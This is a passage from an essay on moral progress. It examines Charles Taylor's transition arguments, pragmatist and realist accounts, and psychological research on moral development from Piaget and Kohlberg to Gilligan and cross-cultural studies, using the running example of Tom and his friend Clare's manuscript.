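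But Tom is telling this story about himself. Historians call accounts that present the past as steady progress towards the present "Whig history", and the Blog of the APA's *Vindicating Moral Progress* (2021) admits that the idea of moral progress initially sounds like that kind of account. People who have changed their values generally have a story about why they were right to, and those who might have told it differently may be dead or out of favour.

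Taylor guards against this by requiring that no equally plausible story run the other way. We can test Tom's case by trying to write one. Suppose he had started out caring about his friends' growth and then given it up. He might say, "I used to treat my friends as pupils. Clare asked what I thought of her book and I gave her a lesson. Now I just answer the question as kindly as I can." This is a decent story. It explains why he once cared about his friends' growth and how that led him astray, so it seems to meet MacIntyre's requirement too.

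The asymmetry is therefore much less clear for Tom than for Galileo. To find it, we would need to know more about Tom's friends, such as whether they found his advice useful or exhausting. We would also want to know whether people who have held both sets of values tend to move in one direction, and what those who moved back say about it. A one-way trend wouldn't be conclusive, since fashion can produce one. But if many people moved back and gave good reasons, Tom's story would be much weaker evidence of progress.

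This form of argument can still work in ethics, but only if the earlier view was failing by its own standards, and it gives no reason for change to someone whose values have never caused him any trouble.

### Succeeding where the earlier view predicted failure

Taylor's other scientific example is the rise of modern science as a whole. Before the seventeenth century, explaining something largely meant finding its place in a meaningful order, and people also learned how to live by understanding that order. Modern scientists look for mechanisms and tend to judge their success by prediction and control. An Aristotelian could reply that he never wanted control. He could add, as Taylor imagines ecological critics doing, that modern civilisation has failed spectacularly at living in tune with the world. Taylor thinks that if the two sides had debated before either had any results, neither would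 have won.

The success of modern science ended the draw. The older view had always allowed for "empirics", who found out by trial how to produce certain effects, but it implied that they would never discover anything exact or general. They did make such discoveries, and the older view couldn't account for them. Its defenders couldn't dismiss the achievement as irrelevant either, because everyone recognises some link between understanding a thing and being able to do something with it. Taylor gives the example of a garage mechanic, who understands what is under the bonnet in a way that Taylor does not.

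Taylor's moral parallel is the change in attitudes to cruel punishment. Michel Foucault's *Discipline and Punish* opens with a mid-eighteenth-century execution by torture. Taylor thinks that people at the time considered pain bad but thought other considerations outweighed it. They believed that human society mirrored a larger cosmic order, and that a terrible crime required a terrible punishment to undo the damage to that order. Once people had good grounds to give up this picture of the cosmos, they lost a reason for overriding their concern about suffering, and it became rational to make that concern more central.

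The argument seems sound within its scope, but the change it describes is mainly in how much weight people give to pain, which they already cared about. The argument also depends on a change in beliefs about how the world works. Someone who favours gruesome punishments because he thinks they deter murderers can accept modern cosmology without changing his mind about the punishments. Taylor does not claim that the decline of the old cosmology was the only cause, and he allows that some of the other causes may have been sinister.

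The parallel with science is also loose. Aristotelians had to face an achievement that their view implied was impossible. The closest equivalent for punishment would be a society that gave up torture and stayed as orderly as before, although defenders of torture had expected it to become disorderly. Taylor's argument doesn't rely on such a case, but historians could look for one.

A more exact parallel for Tom would involve another friend of Clare's, who always puts tact first and expects any criticism of the dialogue to crush her and end the friendship. Instead, she responds to Tom's criticism by rewriting the book, is pleased with it, and keeps inviting him to dinner. The tactful friend has to explain an outcome he thought very unlikely. He can't call it irrelevant, because Clare's happiness was the reason he valued tact.

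This form depends the most openly on evidence of Taylor's three, because each side must say beforehand what it expects. It works only with outcomes that someone with the earlier view already cares about. If Tom took up flattery and was invited to twice as many parties, a flatterer would call that a great success, but it would give an honest man no reason to change.

### Removing an error

In Taylor's third form of argument, we are confident in the later view because we are confident in the step that led to it. The later view doesn't have to perform better at anything. Suppose Taylor walks into a classroom and thinks he may be seeing an elephant. He shakes his head, rubs his eyes, looks carefully and sees a pink elephant with yellow polka dots. His vague first impression, that there might or might not be an elephant, was far more likely to be true than the second. He nevertheless trusts the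 second, because he knows that clearing his eyes and looking again makes him see better.

In a more serious example, Joe isn't sure whether he loves Anne. He resents her, and he has confusedly assumed that nobody can resent a person they love. When he sees that the two feelings are compatible, his resentment no longer keeps him from seeing that he loves her. He knows his new view of himself is better because he reached it by clearing up a confusion.

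Pete's case is a moral one. He screams at his parents, is arrogant with his younger siblings, and constantly feels cheated of his rights. He later realises that he had been assuming, without quite thinking it, that the family owed him more because he was the eldest. He would never have defended this principle, and he stops believing it once he recognises it for what it is. His view of what family members owe one another has changed, and he regards the change as moral growth.

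Taylor thinks this is the most common form of practical reasoning. One person can also prompt it in another. A social worker might suggest to Pete that he feels cheated as the eldest, and if Pete accepts this, the change follows.

This form of argument applies less easily to extension, because Tom has added a value, whereas Joe and Pete each got rid of something. Taylor lists three moves that by their nature reduce error: removing a contradiction, clearing up a confusion, and recognising a relevant consideration that one had ignored. Tom's change can only be the third, and the argument that it is progress then risks becoming circular again. A contradiction is a mistake whatever a person values, but someone who holds the earlier values might deny that Clare's growth is relevant to what a friend should say about her book.

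Taylor deals with this by requiring that the person cannot dispute that the neglected consideration matters. We can ask how Tom would have reacted, before he changed, if someone had said, "But what about her next book?" If he would have shrugged, the argument doesn't apply to him. If he would have agreed at once that it mattered, he had overlooked something by his own standards.

In this second case Tom did extend his working set of values, even if he could never have denied that her growth mattered, because he had not been choosing by it before. Many cases of moral learning are probably like this, and they avoid the circularity because the earlier Tom provides the standard.

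Another difficulty is that people can feel they have cleared up a confusion when they haven't. Pete's parents had an interest in his accepting their description of him. If they really had favoured the younger children, a patient social worker might have talked him out of a fair complaint, and he might have felt just as relieved. The example also depends on which principles Pete would endorse. Taylor stipulates that Pete would never have endorsed the principle behind his resentment, but he might have if his family left the whole farm to the eldest son.

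The other difficulty is that removing one error can make things worse if it was offsetting another. Suppose that Tom overrates his own judgement of novels but is too timid to share it. If he loses only the timidity, he has corrected a fault but become a more harmful critic. So this form of argument can show only that someone has improved in one respect. Even for that, we need independent evidence that the error existed, and we need to check how the person's other choices changed once it was gone.

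### The limits of transition arguments

All three forms of transition argument support only the claim that people who hold the earlier view would gain by moving to the later one, whatever turns out to be true in the end. They leave open whether some third view is better still. Taylor contrasts this with establishing that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, which rules out the cube, the fourth power and every other rival at once. He quotes MacIntyre's remark that the most anyone can claim is to have the best account so far, and that people's ideas of what makes an account the best will change too.

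Tom therefore can't use his own story to criticise a friend who has decided never to read manuscripts. That friend started with different values, and may have found a better way to avoid the difficulty.

Taylor also concedes that people from very different cultures may share too little for such arguments to work. He says we barely understand the place of human sacrifice in Aztec life, and that relativism still has some support. He only denies that anyone can know in advance which disputes argument cannot resolve.

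He sketches how an argument could start even between people with very different values. He thinks that once people can imagine a society that gives everyone equal respect, the idea immediately appeals to them, and opponents have to explain what is wrong with it. A defender of women's subordination ends up saying that women are of course human beings, but that the order of things unfortunately requires them to have a different role, or that they are less capable. Other people can examine these claims, and many of them have turned out to be false.

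It is hard to argue that a change is progress to someone who cannot imagine the alternative at all. Taylor discusses a code of honour under which a man may feel obliged to kill a kinswoman who has lost her chastity. If the man takes his own idea of honour as final, and attributes other societies' ideas to the depravity of foreigners, there is nothing to discuss. He might begin to wonder what true honour is if he took other societies' ideas seriously and saw that honour also has to fit with God's demands. Getting him that far may take more than argument, and Taylor admits that the man may be unhappier afterwards and may have lost something valuable.

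Taylor still calls this a gain, because each culture is one possibility among many, and a person who can't conceive of any other is missing a fact about human life. That seems right, but it shows only that the man knows more, not that the values he adopts next are better than his old ones. Tom's case is easier because he shares almost everything with the man he was last month.

### Progress as solving problems

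Some philosophers in the pragmatist tradition of John Dewey measure progress by the problems people overcome. Nobody needs a theory of perfect health to know that a sick person's recovery is an improvement. The pragmatists hope to avoid circularity in the same way, by using the problem itself to determine what would count as better.

According to Wilkinson's *On Progress* (2025), the philosopher Philip Kitcher regards an ethical code as a "social technology" for dealing with instability and conflict. These arise from what Kitcher calls altruism failures, in which members of a group act without regard to one another's interests. Albersmeier summarises Kitcher's view of moral progress as an increase in functionality, so a code improves when it becomes better at dealing with instability and conflict.

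Suppose everyone in Clare's writing group wants careful criticism but no one wants the work of giving it, so they exchange quick compliments and resent one another. A norm of naming the faults a writer can fix would reduce both the neglect and the resentment, and Kitcher could count it as progress. His account covers less of what Tom learns on his own, because it starts from a group's problem.

Amanda Roth's *Ethical Progress as Problem-Resolving* (2012) likewise treats ethical progress as resolving problems. An account of this kind can start with whatever difficulty people actually face, including one person's uncertainty about what to say to a friend, without tying every problem to one original function of morality. That makes it a better fit for Tom, but it offers less guidance in advance about which difficulties matter.

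As Wilkinson describes her position, Rahel Jaeggi declines to define progress as a change for the better, because "better" would already require a goal. She judges a change by how it came about. In her view, crises arise from contradictions or dysfunctions within a "form of life", the shared norms, practices and institutions through which people live together. Progress occurs when people, usually acting together in social movements, resolve a crisis by learning from earlier successes and failures, and regression occurs when something blocks that learning. She expects people who make progress to amend their form of life and build on it rather than replace it.

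Kitcher and Jaeggi could therefore disagree about whether a lucky accident counts as progress. Suppose the writing group adopted its norm only because a member misread the minutes, and the quarrels then stopped. The code would be working better, as Kitcher requires, but on Jaeggi's account it is hard to see what anyone would have learned. Buchanan and Powell partly agree with Jaeggi. They hold that a change is moral progress in the strong sense only if it involves an improvement in people's moral capacities or in how they use them.

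The obvious objection to all these accounts is that a bad value can solve a problem. A government can end years of unrest by terrifying a minority into silence, and a family can stop quarrelling at dinner once the daughters have learned not to complain.

Kitcher can answer that terror is itself an altruism failure, because those who use it ignore the interests of the people they silence. This is a good answer, but it assumes that those interests count morally. Jaeggi can answer that nobody in such a society has really learned anything, but a secret police force does learn from its failures in the ordinary sense of the word. Wilkinson objects that Jaeggi needs some prior norm to tell which situations are crises, which lessons are right, and when a learning process has gone wrong.

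His objection seems decisive against the idea that problems can replace moral standards. It is weaker against the modest defence of Dewey, that people can rely on their other values while they test a new one. Like Taylor's arguments, that defence starts from what people already accept. Treating progress as problem-solving also helps anyone collecting evidence, who would need to find out whether the problem went away, whether it came back somewhere else, and what the people made worse off by the solution think of it. They would need to question the daughters separately from their parents.

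### Deepening an old value

Michele Moody-Adams doubts that moral progress requires new values. In *The Idea of Moral Progress* (1999), she argues that progress in moral belief means a deeper grasp of concepts people already have, such as justice or compassion, and that progress in practice means applying that understanding in behaviour and institutions. Philosophical Disquisitions (2019) uses freedom as an example. On her view, the world can become freer according to a particular conception of freedom, but nobody can say that it has become better without qualification.

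This gives her a direct answer to the circularity objection. The earlier and later views share a concept, which provides the standard for comparing them. She would probably say that Tom has discovered more of what kindness to a friend involves. If so, he has not made an extension, and is more like Chang's Ann and Betty, who could recognise sexual harassment before they had a term for it.

Many real cases probably fit this description better than they fit extension, but the description is too easy to apply. A man who takes up flattery can say that he now understands kindness more deeply, and an inquisitor could have said that burning a heretic to save other souls was a deeper form of charity. Both use an old word, so we need a way to tell a deeper understanding from a distorted one. Taylor's arguments could provide it. If Tom's new idea of kindness explains why his earlier attempts at it kept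 going wrong, and the flatterer's explains no such failures, we have a reason to call only Tom's deeper.

*The dynamics of moral progress* criticises Moody-Adams on a different point. It argues that progress comes mainly from changes in the social, economic and intellectual conditions in which people make moral judgements, not from new insight by particular individuals. The two positions partly answer different questions, since Moody-Adams's concerns what progress consists in and the paper's concerns what causes it. Suppose Tom began to care about Clare's growth only because he had taken a job as a teacher. That would explain the change without showing whether it was an improvement, though it would give us reason to doubt that he had simply thought harder about kindness.

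### Whether progress needs a moral truth

Moral realists believe in moral facts independent of anyone's opinion, so for them one set of values is better than another simply if it is closer to the truth. This standard isn't circular, because it doesn't depend on Tom's old view or his new one. But Tom can't consult the truth directly, so he has to rely on his own judgement, which is in doubt.

Some realists argue in the opposite direction, from progress to truth. Albersmeier cites Michael Huemer (2016), who argues that moral realism best explains progress towards liberal values. This resembles the familiar argument that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true.

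It is hard to use this argument without telling history from the winners' side, because someone has to decide that the movement towards liberal values was progress, or at least that it was the kind of agreement that would result from truth and not from trade, schooling or military power. Albersmeier also reports replies from philosophers who reject realism. Jesse Prinz points out that people can evaluate moral change by non-moral standards. Another reply draws on the work of anti-realists about science, who explain why theories succeed without supposing that they are true.

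Transition arguments don't seem to need moral realism, although Taylor's description of the later view as "less false" suggests that there is a truth to approach. A person who removes a contradiction from his values improves them by his own standards, whether or not any moral facts exist.

The two positions have different implications for an imagined society whose values are all corrupt but fit together well. Its members could go through one transition after another, each clearing up a confusion, and become more consistently cruel. A realist can say that they are moving away from the truth, but someone who recognises no standard beyond people's own commitments would find it harder to explain what is wrong. This is an advantage of realism as an account of what "better" means. However, it doesn't help the members of that society, who would have no way of checking whether they were moving away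 from the truth, and no survey or experiment on Tom could show whether realism is true.

### Judging by standards that may be mistaken

Buchanan and Powell argue that any account of moral progress should be provisional. Earlier generations were wrong about much of morality, and the causes of their mistakes, such as motivated reasoning and clinging to false beliefs after being corrected, still affect people now. It would therefore be rash to define progress as closer compliance with the norms we currently think valid.

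Buchanan and Powell stress that this holds even if moral realism is true, because nobody can claim to see all the moral facts yet. It also holds if constructivists are right that the valid norms are those an ideal process of reasoning would produce, because actual reasoning is never ideal. The point is about what people know, so it doesn't imply that the facts about progress change.

They also think progress may come in several kinds that no single formula covers, including better compliance with valid norms and better motives. Their list is open to revision, and so are the examples on it. Abandoning the norm against unmarried women having children looks like progress, for example, but they allow that keeping it might have been better overall in an unjust society where poor unmarried mothers get little support. They add that people might one day refuse to call a change progress unless those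 who brought it about used decent means.

Buchanan and Powell mostly agree with the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who recommends judging modest improvements on the way things are now. They use a dilemma from Gaus to answer the possible objection that progress needs a clearer target, such as an ideal society. If the ideal is close to the present, we may understand it well enough to judge it, but it probably shares our prejudices. If it is very different, we know too little about what living in it would be like, or whether anyone could reach it by acceptable means.

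This supports local comparisons, but Buchanan and Powell admit that people who only make small changes may leave the worst injustices alone because they can't see them. Buchanan and Powell think the risk is smaller where disadvantaged people can speak and others take them seriously, and where society tolerates experiments in different ways of living.

The account could still seem empty, since "this is progress, unless we are wrong" can be said of any change. Their best answer is to examine how people reached the judgement. They trust it more if those people had good information, heard opposing views and guarded against predictable bias. Bias caused by inequality is one of their main worries. They retell Tocqueville's example of a French aristocrat's letter to her daughter. The letter shows that she is a loving grandmother, but it also mentions that after a tax protest in the village by the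 family's estate, the authorities broke the protest's leader on the wheel and hanged thirteen others. She approves of the punishments as a warning to others, especially against throwing stones into their governors' gardens.

Inequality can also produce misleading evidence that it is justified. If a society keeps women out of school and gives them only menial work, they have little chance to show what they can do, and everyday experience seems to confirm that they are less rational than men. Even careful observers may conclude that the arrangement suits everyone.

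This answers the worry about winners' history better than anything in the transition arguments, because it directs attention to who tells the story and who could have contradicted them. Tom is judging his own improvement, and Clare, who wants his good opinion, may be reluctant to tell him that he was patronising. Her thanks are therefore weaker evidence than the same words said to someone else after he has left the room.

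The reply is partly circular, because saying that everyone affected should get a hearing is already taking a moral position. Buchanan and Powell accept something similar about human rights when they argue that people can best judge whether the spread of those rights is progress where the rights are already partly in place. But even someone who doesn't believe in equality has a reason to give everyone an equal hearing, because the people left out know things that the others don't. Even the grandmother would have done well to ask in the village if she had wanted to find out why people were throwing stones into gardens.

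## Experiments on moral development

Tom is imaginary, so a philosopher can choose how his story ends. Psychologists have studied how moral reasoning changes in real children, and some have tried to cause these changes. Many of their experiments test the idea that people learn when their present way of thinking fails on a problem.

### Piaget on how thinking reorganises

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget called this process equilibration. A five-year-old who watches someone roll a ball of clay into a sausage may say there is now more clay, because the sausage is longer, and a moment later that there is less, because it is thinner. Her two ways of judging give opposite answers, and looking harder doesn't help. She resolves this when she realises that the sausage got thinner because it got longer, so the amount of clay is the same. Length and thickness still matter to her, but she now understands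 how they are related, much as Chang's comprehensive value relates honesty to tact.

Piaget applied similar ideas to morality in *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932). According to Crain's *Theories of Development* (1985), Piaget found that children younger than ten or eleven regard rules as fixed by adults or by God and judge acts mainly by their consequences. They consider a boy who breaks fifteen cups by accident naughtier than one who breaks one cup while stealing jam. Older children consider what each boy intended and think people may change a rule if everyone agrees.

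MoralEdK12's *Moral Development and Education* describes how playing together helps cause this shift. Children want a game that everyone finds fair, and following the rules strictly sometimes prevents that. For example, making everyone throw from the same line is hard on somebody's four-year-old brother. Cases like this can lead the children to ask what the rule is for.

### Kohlberg's six stages

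Lawrence Kohlberg, a psychologist at Harvard, extended Piaget's approach into adulthood. He began by interviewing American boys about moral dilemmas. In the best known, a woman is dying of cancer, and a druggist is charging $2,000 for a small dose of a drug that might save her. He paid $200 for the radium in it. Her husband, Heinz, can raise only half the price, and the druggist won't lower it or wait for the rest, so Heinz breaks in and steals the drug. In *Indoctrination versus Relativity in Value Education* (1971), Kohlberg reports a survey in which 75 percent of American adults said the theft was wrong, though most said they might do it themselves.

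Kohlberg studied the reasons people gave for their moral judgments and sorted them into six stages. The reasons and questions below are invented examples of how the reasoning at each stage might fail.

| Stage | What someone might say about Heinz | A question this leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Punishment and obedience | He shouldn't steal, because he would go to prison. | What if he would also be punished for letting her die? |
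| 2. Exchange and self-interest | He should steal the drug if he needs his wife. | The druggist needs his money, so who is right? |
| 3. Approval and good intentions | A loving husband would steal it. | What if the dying woman were a stranger? |
| 4. Law and social order | He must obey the law, or nobody will. | What if the law itself is unjust? |
| 5. Social contract and rights | The law should serve everyone's welfare and protect the right to life. | What if people's agreements don't cover the case? |
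| 6. Universal principles | A life comes before property, whoever's life it is. | Kohlberg thought that this stage could resolve the conflict. |

At each stage, a person is supposed to be able to solve problems that they could not solve at the stage before. At Stage 1, a child confuses the value of a life with the value of possessions. Kohlberg's example is Tommy, who at age ten compared one important person with many unimportant people by asking who had more furniture. By Stage 2, a child can tell the two kinds of value apart and rank life above property, so stealing to save a life can make sense to him.

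*Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task* (Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden, 2001) describes the step from Stage 3 to Stage 4 in a similar way. A person who judges by the expectations of his immediate group realises that everybody else is probably doing the same. He then sees the limits of this approach and begins to think about society as a whole.

### Why a stage is not a value

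As Nisan and Koriat (1989) explain, Kohlberg's approach infers a person's stage from the quality of their reasons, not from what they choose. Two people can therefore disagree about what Heinz should do and be at the same stage. Kohlberg asked Taiwanese boys about a man whose wife is starving. Many said he should steal food for her because her funeral would be expensive. In a village of the Atayal, an aboriginal people of Taiwan, funerals mattered less, and boys said he should steal because he needed his wife to cook. Kohlberg put both answers at Stage 2.

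People can also change stages without gaining a value. Kohlberg followed a boy named Richard, who at sixteen thought life was sacred because it came from God, at twenty appealed to equal human rights, and at twenty-four said that life had inherent worth. He valued human life throughout, but his reasons changed. Conversely, Tom could begin to care about Clare's growth as a writer while still reasoning at Stage 3, as someone who wants to be a good friend.

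The evidence about stages is therefore only partly relevant to extension. The psychologist James Rest, whom Boom and colleagues quote, said that a new stage transforms the previous one rather than simply being added to it. Experiments on stages can still help test whether conflict leads people to change their moral thinking, and whether they tend to prefer the new way of thinking once they understand it. But when a child moves up a stage, we can't infer that his working set contains anything new.

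Stage 6 is a partial exception, because Kohlberg thought fully principled reasoning had to be about justice. That makes Stage 6 look more like a value that settles conflicts between other values. Crysdale (1987), in *From "Is" to "Ought"*, objects that Kohlberg never makes clear whether the universal core of morality is a form of reasoning or has justice as its content.

### Trying to change how children reason

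Elliot Turiel published an early experimental test on a group of boys in 1966. He identified each boy's main stage of reasoning, then gave the boys conflicting arguments about further dilemmas. Some heard arguments one stage below their own, some one stage above, and some two stages above. *A test of the effects of reinforcement and cognitive conflict on moral judgment* (Doornink, 1972) reports that arguments one stage above produced the most change.

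The result suggests that people are readiest to learn the next stage up from their own. If the boys had only been copying an adult, arguments two stages up should have worked about as well as arguments one stage up, and lower arguments might have worked at least as well, since they were easier to understand. Kohlberg tells a story about his six-year-old son that fits this. The boy thought people avoided stealing only because they feared the police. When Kohlberg explained that most people wouldn't want others to take things from them, his son replied that it was "sort of crazy not to steal" if there were no police.

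Doornink points out that Turiel's final test reused situations from the first one. The boys might therefore have learned better answers to those stories without changing how they reasoned about anything else.

A later experiment by Keasey, which Doornink also describes, used new stories to measure changes in reasoning. Every child in the treatment groups heard an opinion that contradicted their own. One group heard no reasons for it, another heard reasons at their own stage, and a third heard reasons one stage higher. All three groups improved more than the control group, but the experiment did not support the idea that the level of the reasons mattered.

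This counts against the claim that children need to hear reasoning from the next stage. Perhaps they only need someone to disagree with them, and can then work out the rest themselves. Tom might likewise change his mind after another friend says only, "I'd have told her", without offering a new value or even a reason.

Things other than conflict also change children's judgements. Albert Bandura and Frederick McDonald (1963) had children watch adults who judged stories differently from them. Some children shifted from judging by consequences to judging by intentions, and others shifted in the opposite direction. According to Doornink, a replication found that such changes lasted at least two weeks. Other researchers used rewards to change children's judgements.

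We might distinguish learning from imitation by checking whether the change carries over to new cases. In one study Doornink cites, the change carried over only when children did a task that made them think, not when they watched someone else. But in another study, children who had received rewards also applied the change to new stories. So if Tom applies his new value to the next friend's manuscript, more than his view of Clare's case has changed, but we still can't tell whether he was persuaded or trained.

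### Discussing dilemmas in class

Moshe Blatt and Kohlberg tested these ideas in schools and published their main report in 1975. They used a method Kohlberg had already described, in which a teacher got pupils at neighbouring stages to argue about a dilemma, supported and clarified the higher-stage arguments, and then repeated this with the next pair of stages. Over about four months, 35 percent of the pupils moved up one stage, compared with 5 percent of the control group.

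If the two groups were otherwise similar, about three in ten pupils moved because of the programme. That is a respectable result for a few months of lessons, but most pupils did not move.

The teacher's role makes the result harder to interpret. Pupils may have changed because they saw that the other argument solved their problem, or because the teacher seemed to prefer it. The teacher supported the argument just above the pupils' own, so pupils who only wanted to please the teacher would also have had reason to choose it. This weakens Kohlberg's likely reply that such pupils would pick the most impressive argument instead. A better test would include a class in which the teacher supported the lower argument with equal enthusiasm.

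In 1985, André Schlaefli, Rest and Stephen Thoma combined 55 studies of moral education that used Rest's Defining Issues Test, in which people rate the importance of considerations that someone else has written. Programmes built around dilemma discussion raised scores by an average of about 0.4 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of a class to roughly the top third. Ordinary courses in the humanities and social studies raised scores by only about 0.1. The meta-analysis is good evidence that discussion changes which considerations people rate highly, but weaker evidence that they would think of those considerations themselves or act on them.

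### Which reasons people prefer

Rest, Turiel and Kohlberg (1969) asked children to respond to advice written at different stages of moral reasoning. Doornink reports that the children preferred reasoning above their own stage to reasoning below it, but found the higher reasoning harder to understand. Kohlberg concluded that people prefer the highest stage they can comprehend. People understand all the stages below their own and often the next one up, so their preference isn't just for the most familiar reasoning.

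Boom and colleagues describe a 1984 study by Walker, de Vries and Bichard that controlled for the difficulty of the language, in case the higher-stage advice had simply sounded cleverer. Participants still tended to prefer higher-stage reasoning.

Boom and colleagues then ran a larger test with 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high school students. After reading a dilemma, each participant sorted three sets of nine statements about what to do, ranking each set from the most simplistic to the wisest. The statements came from examples in Kohlberg's scoring manual and covered Stages 1 to 5 and the steps in between. Within each set, all the statements supported the same action, so nobody could sort them by whether Heinz should steal. The researchers also kept the statements roughly equal in length and checked that the sentences in later-stage statements were not significantly more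 complex.

The researchers compared the average rank participants gave each stage. If half the participants put Stage 4 above Stage 5 and half did the reverse, the two stages would have about the same average rank, and we would conclude that people saw no consistent difference between them. If nearly everyone put Stage 2 above Stage 1, those averages would be far apart. Because averages can hide a lot of disagreement, the researchers also calculated how closely each person's ordering matched Kohlberg's. They then adjusted the order and spacing of the nine statements to best fit everyone's answers.

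Kohlberg's order of the stages fit best, despite large differences between individuals. Participants agreed most about the lower stages and least about the higher ones, and where agreement broke down depended on how developed the group's reasoning was. We would expect this if people can see the faults in ways of thinking they have outgrown but can't yet judge those they haven't reached.

The researchers told participants to ignore whether they agreed with the action. They also avoided asking which statement was the most moral, because the Dutch word "moreel" sounds old-fashioned to students. These were sensible decisions, but they mean that the study measured how wise a reason seemed, and people can find a reason wise while disagreeing with its conclusion.

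Hofmann, Miller and Epstein found no clear evidence of a specific order when they repeated, in *Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment*, a 1978 analysis of the Defining Issues Test that had supported Kohlberg's stages. They recruited 234 people in three age groups, and their adults were more representative than the original study's. Their result doesn't refute Boom and colleagues' finding, because Boom and colleagues used a different task. But Boom and colleagues' Dutch participants were all at university, where people spend several years learning which arguments count as sophisticated, so I expect the order to appear more clearly among them than among adults in general.

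### Following the same boys for twenty years

Preferences don't show the order in which people change, so researchers need to follow the same people over time. Kohlberg claimed in 1971 that all movement was forward and that nobody skipped a stage. Yet in the same paper he says that most of the college students reasoning at Stage 2 had been at Stage 3 or 4 in high school, so by his own scoring they had gone backwards. He explains, perhaps correctly, that they had rejected conventional morality while looking for values of their own, and that the middle-class ones all grew out of it.

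Anne Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues published a fuller test in 1983. They had interviewed 58 American boys every three or four years for about twenty years, starting when the boys were ten, thirteen or sixteen. No one skipped a stage, and scores fell between consecutive interviews only about 4 percent of the time, which is rare enough that it could be scoring error. By then Kohlberg's group had rewritten the scoring rules, partly because of the students who had slipped back to lower stages. That is a reason to be suspicious of the result, but a clear order over twenty years is still hard to dismiss.

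The study provides much stronger evidence for the order of the earlier stages than for the top of the scale. Crysdale notes that Kohlberg later limited his theory to five stages, partly because he lacked evidence for Stage 6, which he kept as a speculative ideal. This seriously limits what we can learn from the data about where moral development ends.

### From later to better

Kohlberg wanted to show that later stages are also morally better. His essay on the subject, *From Is to Ought* (1971), has a subtitle that cheerfully promises to show how to commit the "naturalistic fallacy" without being caught. The fallacy, as he uses the term, is to treat facts about how people think as if they settled how people ought to think. As Crysdale reconstructs it, his argument runs roughly as follows:

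1. Each stage makes distinctions that the previous one missed and organises them into a more consistent whole.
2. A judgement is more fully moral the more it is prescriptive, meaning that it separates what ought to be done from what people happen to want or do, and universalizable, meaning that it applies to everyone in the same position.
3. The changes in the first step make people's judgements more prescriptive and more universalizable.
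4. Later stages are therefore more adequate as moral reasoning.

Experiments can support the first step and perhaps the third. The second is a philosophical claim about morality, which interviews with teenagers can't establish. Kohlberg doesn't claim to derive an "ought" from an "is" alone, but the argument is no stronger than this second premise.

Experiments can show how people's values develop without showing that the later values are better. Imagine a school for con artists where pupils first tell crude lies, then learn to tailor a lie to the victim, and finally learn to build a false identity that survives a background check. They always learn these skills in the same order, learn faster when they argue with pupils one level ahead, and prefer the most advanced method they understand. With excellent experiments, psychologists could establish the order of the stages, some causes of the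 changes, and the pupils' preferences, but these findings wouldn't show that more skilled con artists are better people.

Kohlberg's moral stages have one advantage over the con artists' levels, which is that he says what each stage gets wrong. A Stage 3 reasoner who cares about being a good person may come to see that he ignores strangers for no good reason. If he recognises this as a failure by his own standards, he has the beginnings of one of Taylor's transition arguments. But this has to be shown for each step, even if the order of the stages is well documented.

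Kohlberg proposes a test for the highest stage, in which a decision is justified if anyone involved could accept it without knowing which role they would have. The druggist should therefore imagine that he might be the dying wife. He would presumably rather lose the price of a dose than his life, so Heinz may steal the drug.

Crysdale objects that Heinz still uses the druggist as a means to save his wife, and that the conflict would not have arisen if everyone were willing to take each other's roles. Kohlberg has a reasonable answer to the second point, since the test is meant to determine what people should accept, whether or not they are willing. The test works well when the stakes are as unequal as a life and some money, but less well if the druggist needs the only dose for his own wife. Someone who didn't know which of the two women they would be might ask only for a fair chance, which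 a coin toss would provide better than a theft.

The philosopher William Alston, quoted by Crysdale, raised the deeper objection that a judgement based on "a principle of racial destiny" can be just as prescriptive as one based on justice. The example was pointed because, as Lapsley explains, Kohlberg saw his theory as a response to the Nazi ideas that had sanctioned mass murder.

Kohlberg replied that nobody in his studies had held racial destiny as a universal principle, and that Hitler had said might makes right. The first point is weak, because a survey can't show that a principle is impossible to hold. Crysdale adds that the Nazis did apply their principle to everyone, by telling both Jews and non-Jews what they were entitled to.

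Kohlberg could have replied better by using his own test, because a Nazi who didn't know whether he would turn out to be a Jew would be unlikely to accept the principle. But a convinced Nazi would refuse to take the test because he doesn't think Jewish lives count equally. The test assumes equal concern for everyone, which is a good moral assumption, but it brings back the circularity objection because the later view is judged better by a standard that comes from that view. Crysdale reports that Kohlberg came to accept that empirical evidence can complement philosophical claims but can't prove them.

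### Care as well as justice

Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg, argued in *In a Different Voice* (1982) that his scale undervalued care for particular people. She described how two eleven-year-olds, Jake and Amy, responded to the Heinz dilemma. Jake thought Heinz should steal the drug because a life is worth more than money. Amy looked for another way to get it and worried that if Heinz went to prison, his wife might fall ill again with nobody to help her. Kohlberg's scoring put Amy about a full stage below Jake.

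Amy's answer is somewhat like Dewey's advice to look for options that aren't on the list. She also considered what would happen to the couple after the theft, which Jake left out when he compared life and money. It seems odd to count this against her.

Macmillan's *Children's Moral Values* notes that Kohlberg's original participants were all boys, which may have led him to discount values associated with women. But later evidence for a large difference between the sexes is weak. Sara Jaffee and Janet Hyde combined 113 studies in 2000 and found that women used care reasoning slightly more and men used justice reasoning slightly more.

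This doesn't answer Gilligan's objection to the scale itself, because care might be as mature as justice even if men and women reasoned identically. Kohlberg came to accept that his stages measured reasoning about justice and that morality also includes care. The scale could therefore miss an extension of someone's values. A person at Stage 4 who starts to care about the people his rules affect may have gained an important value, but his score could stay the same.

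### Reasoning in other cultures

Kohlberg believed that people everywhere go through the same stages, at different speeds. He compared boys of ten, thirteen and sixteen in the United States, Taiwan and Mexico, and in villages in Turkey and Yucatán. Older boys generally used higher stages, although Stage 5 was much more common among sixteen-year-olds in the United States than in Taiwan or Mexico. Because he compared different boys at each age, the results fit his sequence but don't show that any boy went through it.

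In 1985, John Snarey reviewed 45 studies from 27 countries and found good support for Kohlberg's earlier stages across cultures, but no Stage 5 reasoning in traditional village societies. Kohlberg could say that villagers face fewer of the conflicts that prompt people to develop such reasoning. Snarey thought the scoring also missed principled reasoning based on values such as community. Both explanations could be true. In 2007, John Gibbs and colleagues reviewed 75 studies from 23 countries and again found broad support for the move from self-interested reasoning to concern for relationships and society.

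The anthropologist Richard Shweder doubted that the top of Kohlberg's scale was universal. He and Nancy Much discussed a version of the Heinz dilemma with an Indian man they call Babaji, who opposed the theft, citing duty and the consequences of sin. Kohlberg's system scored this as conventional reasoning. Shweder thought it had missed a sophisticated moral view that doesn't start from individual rights.

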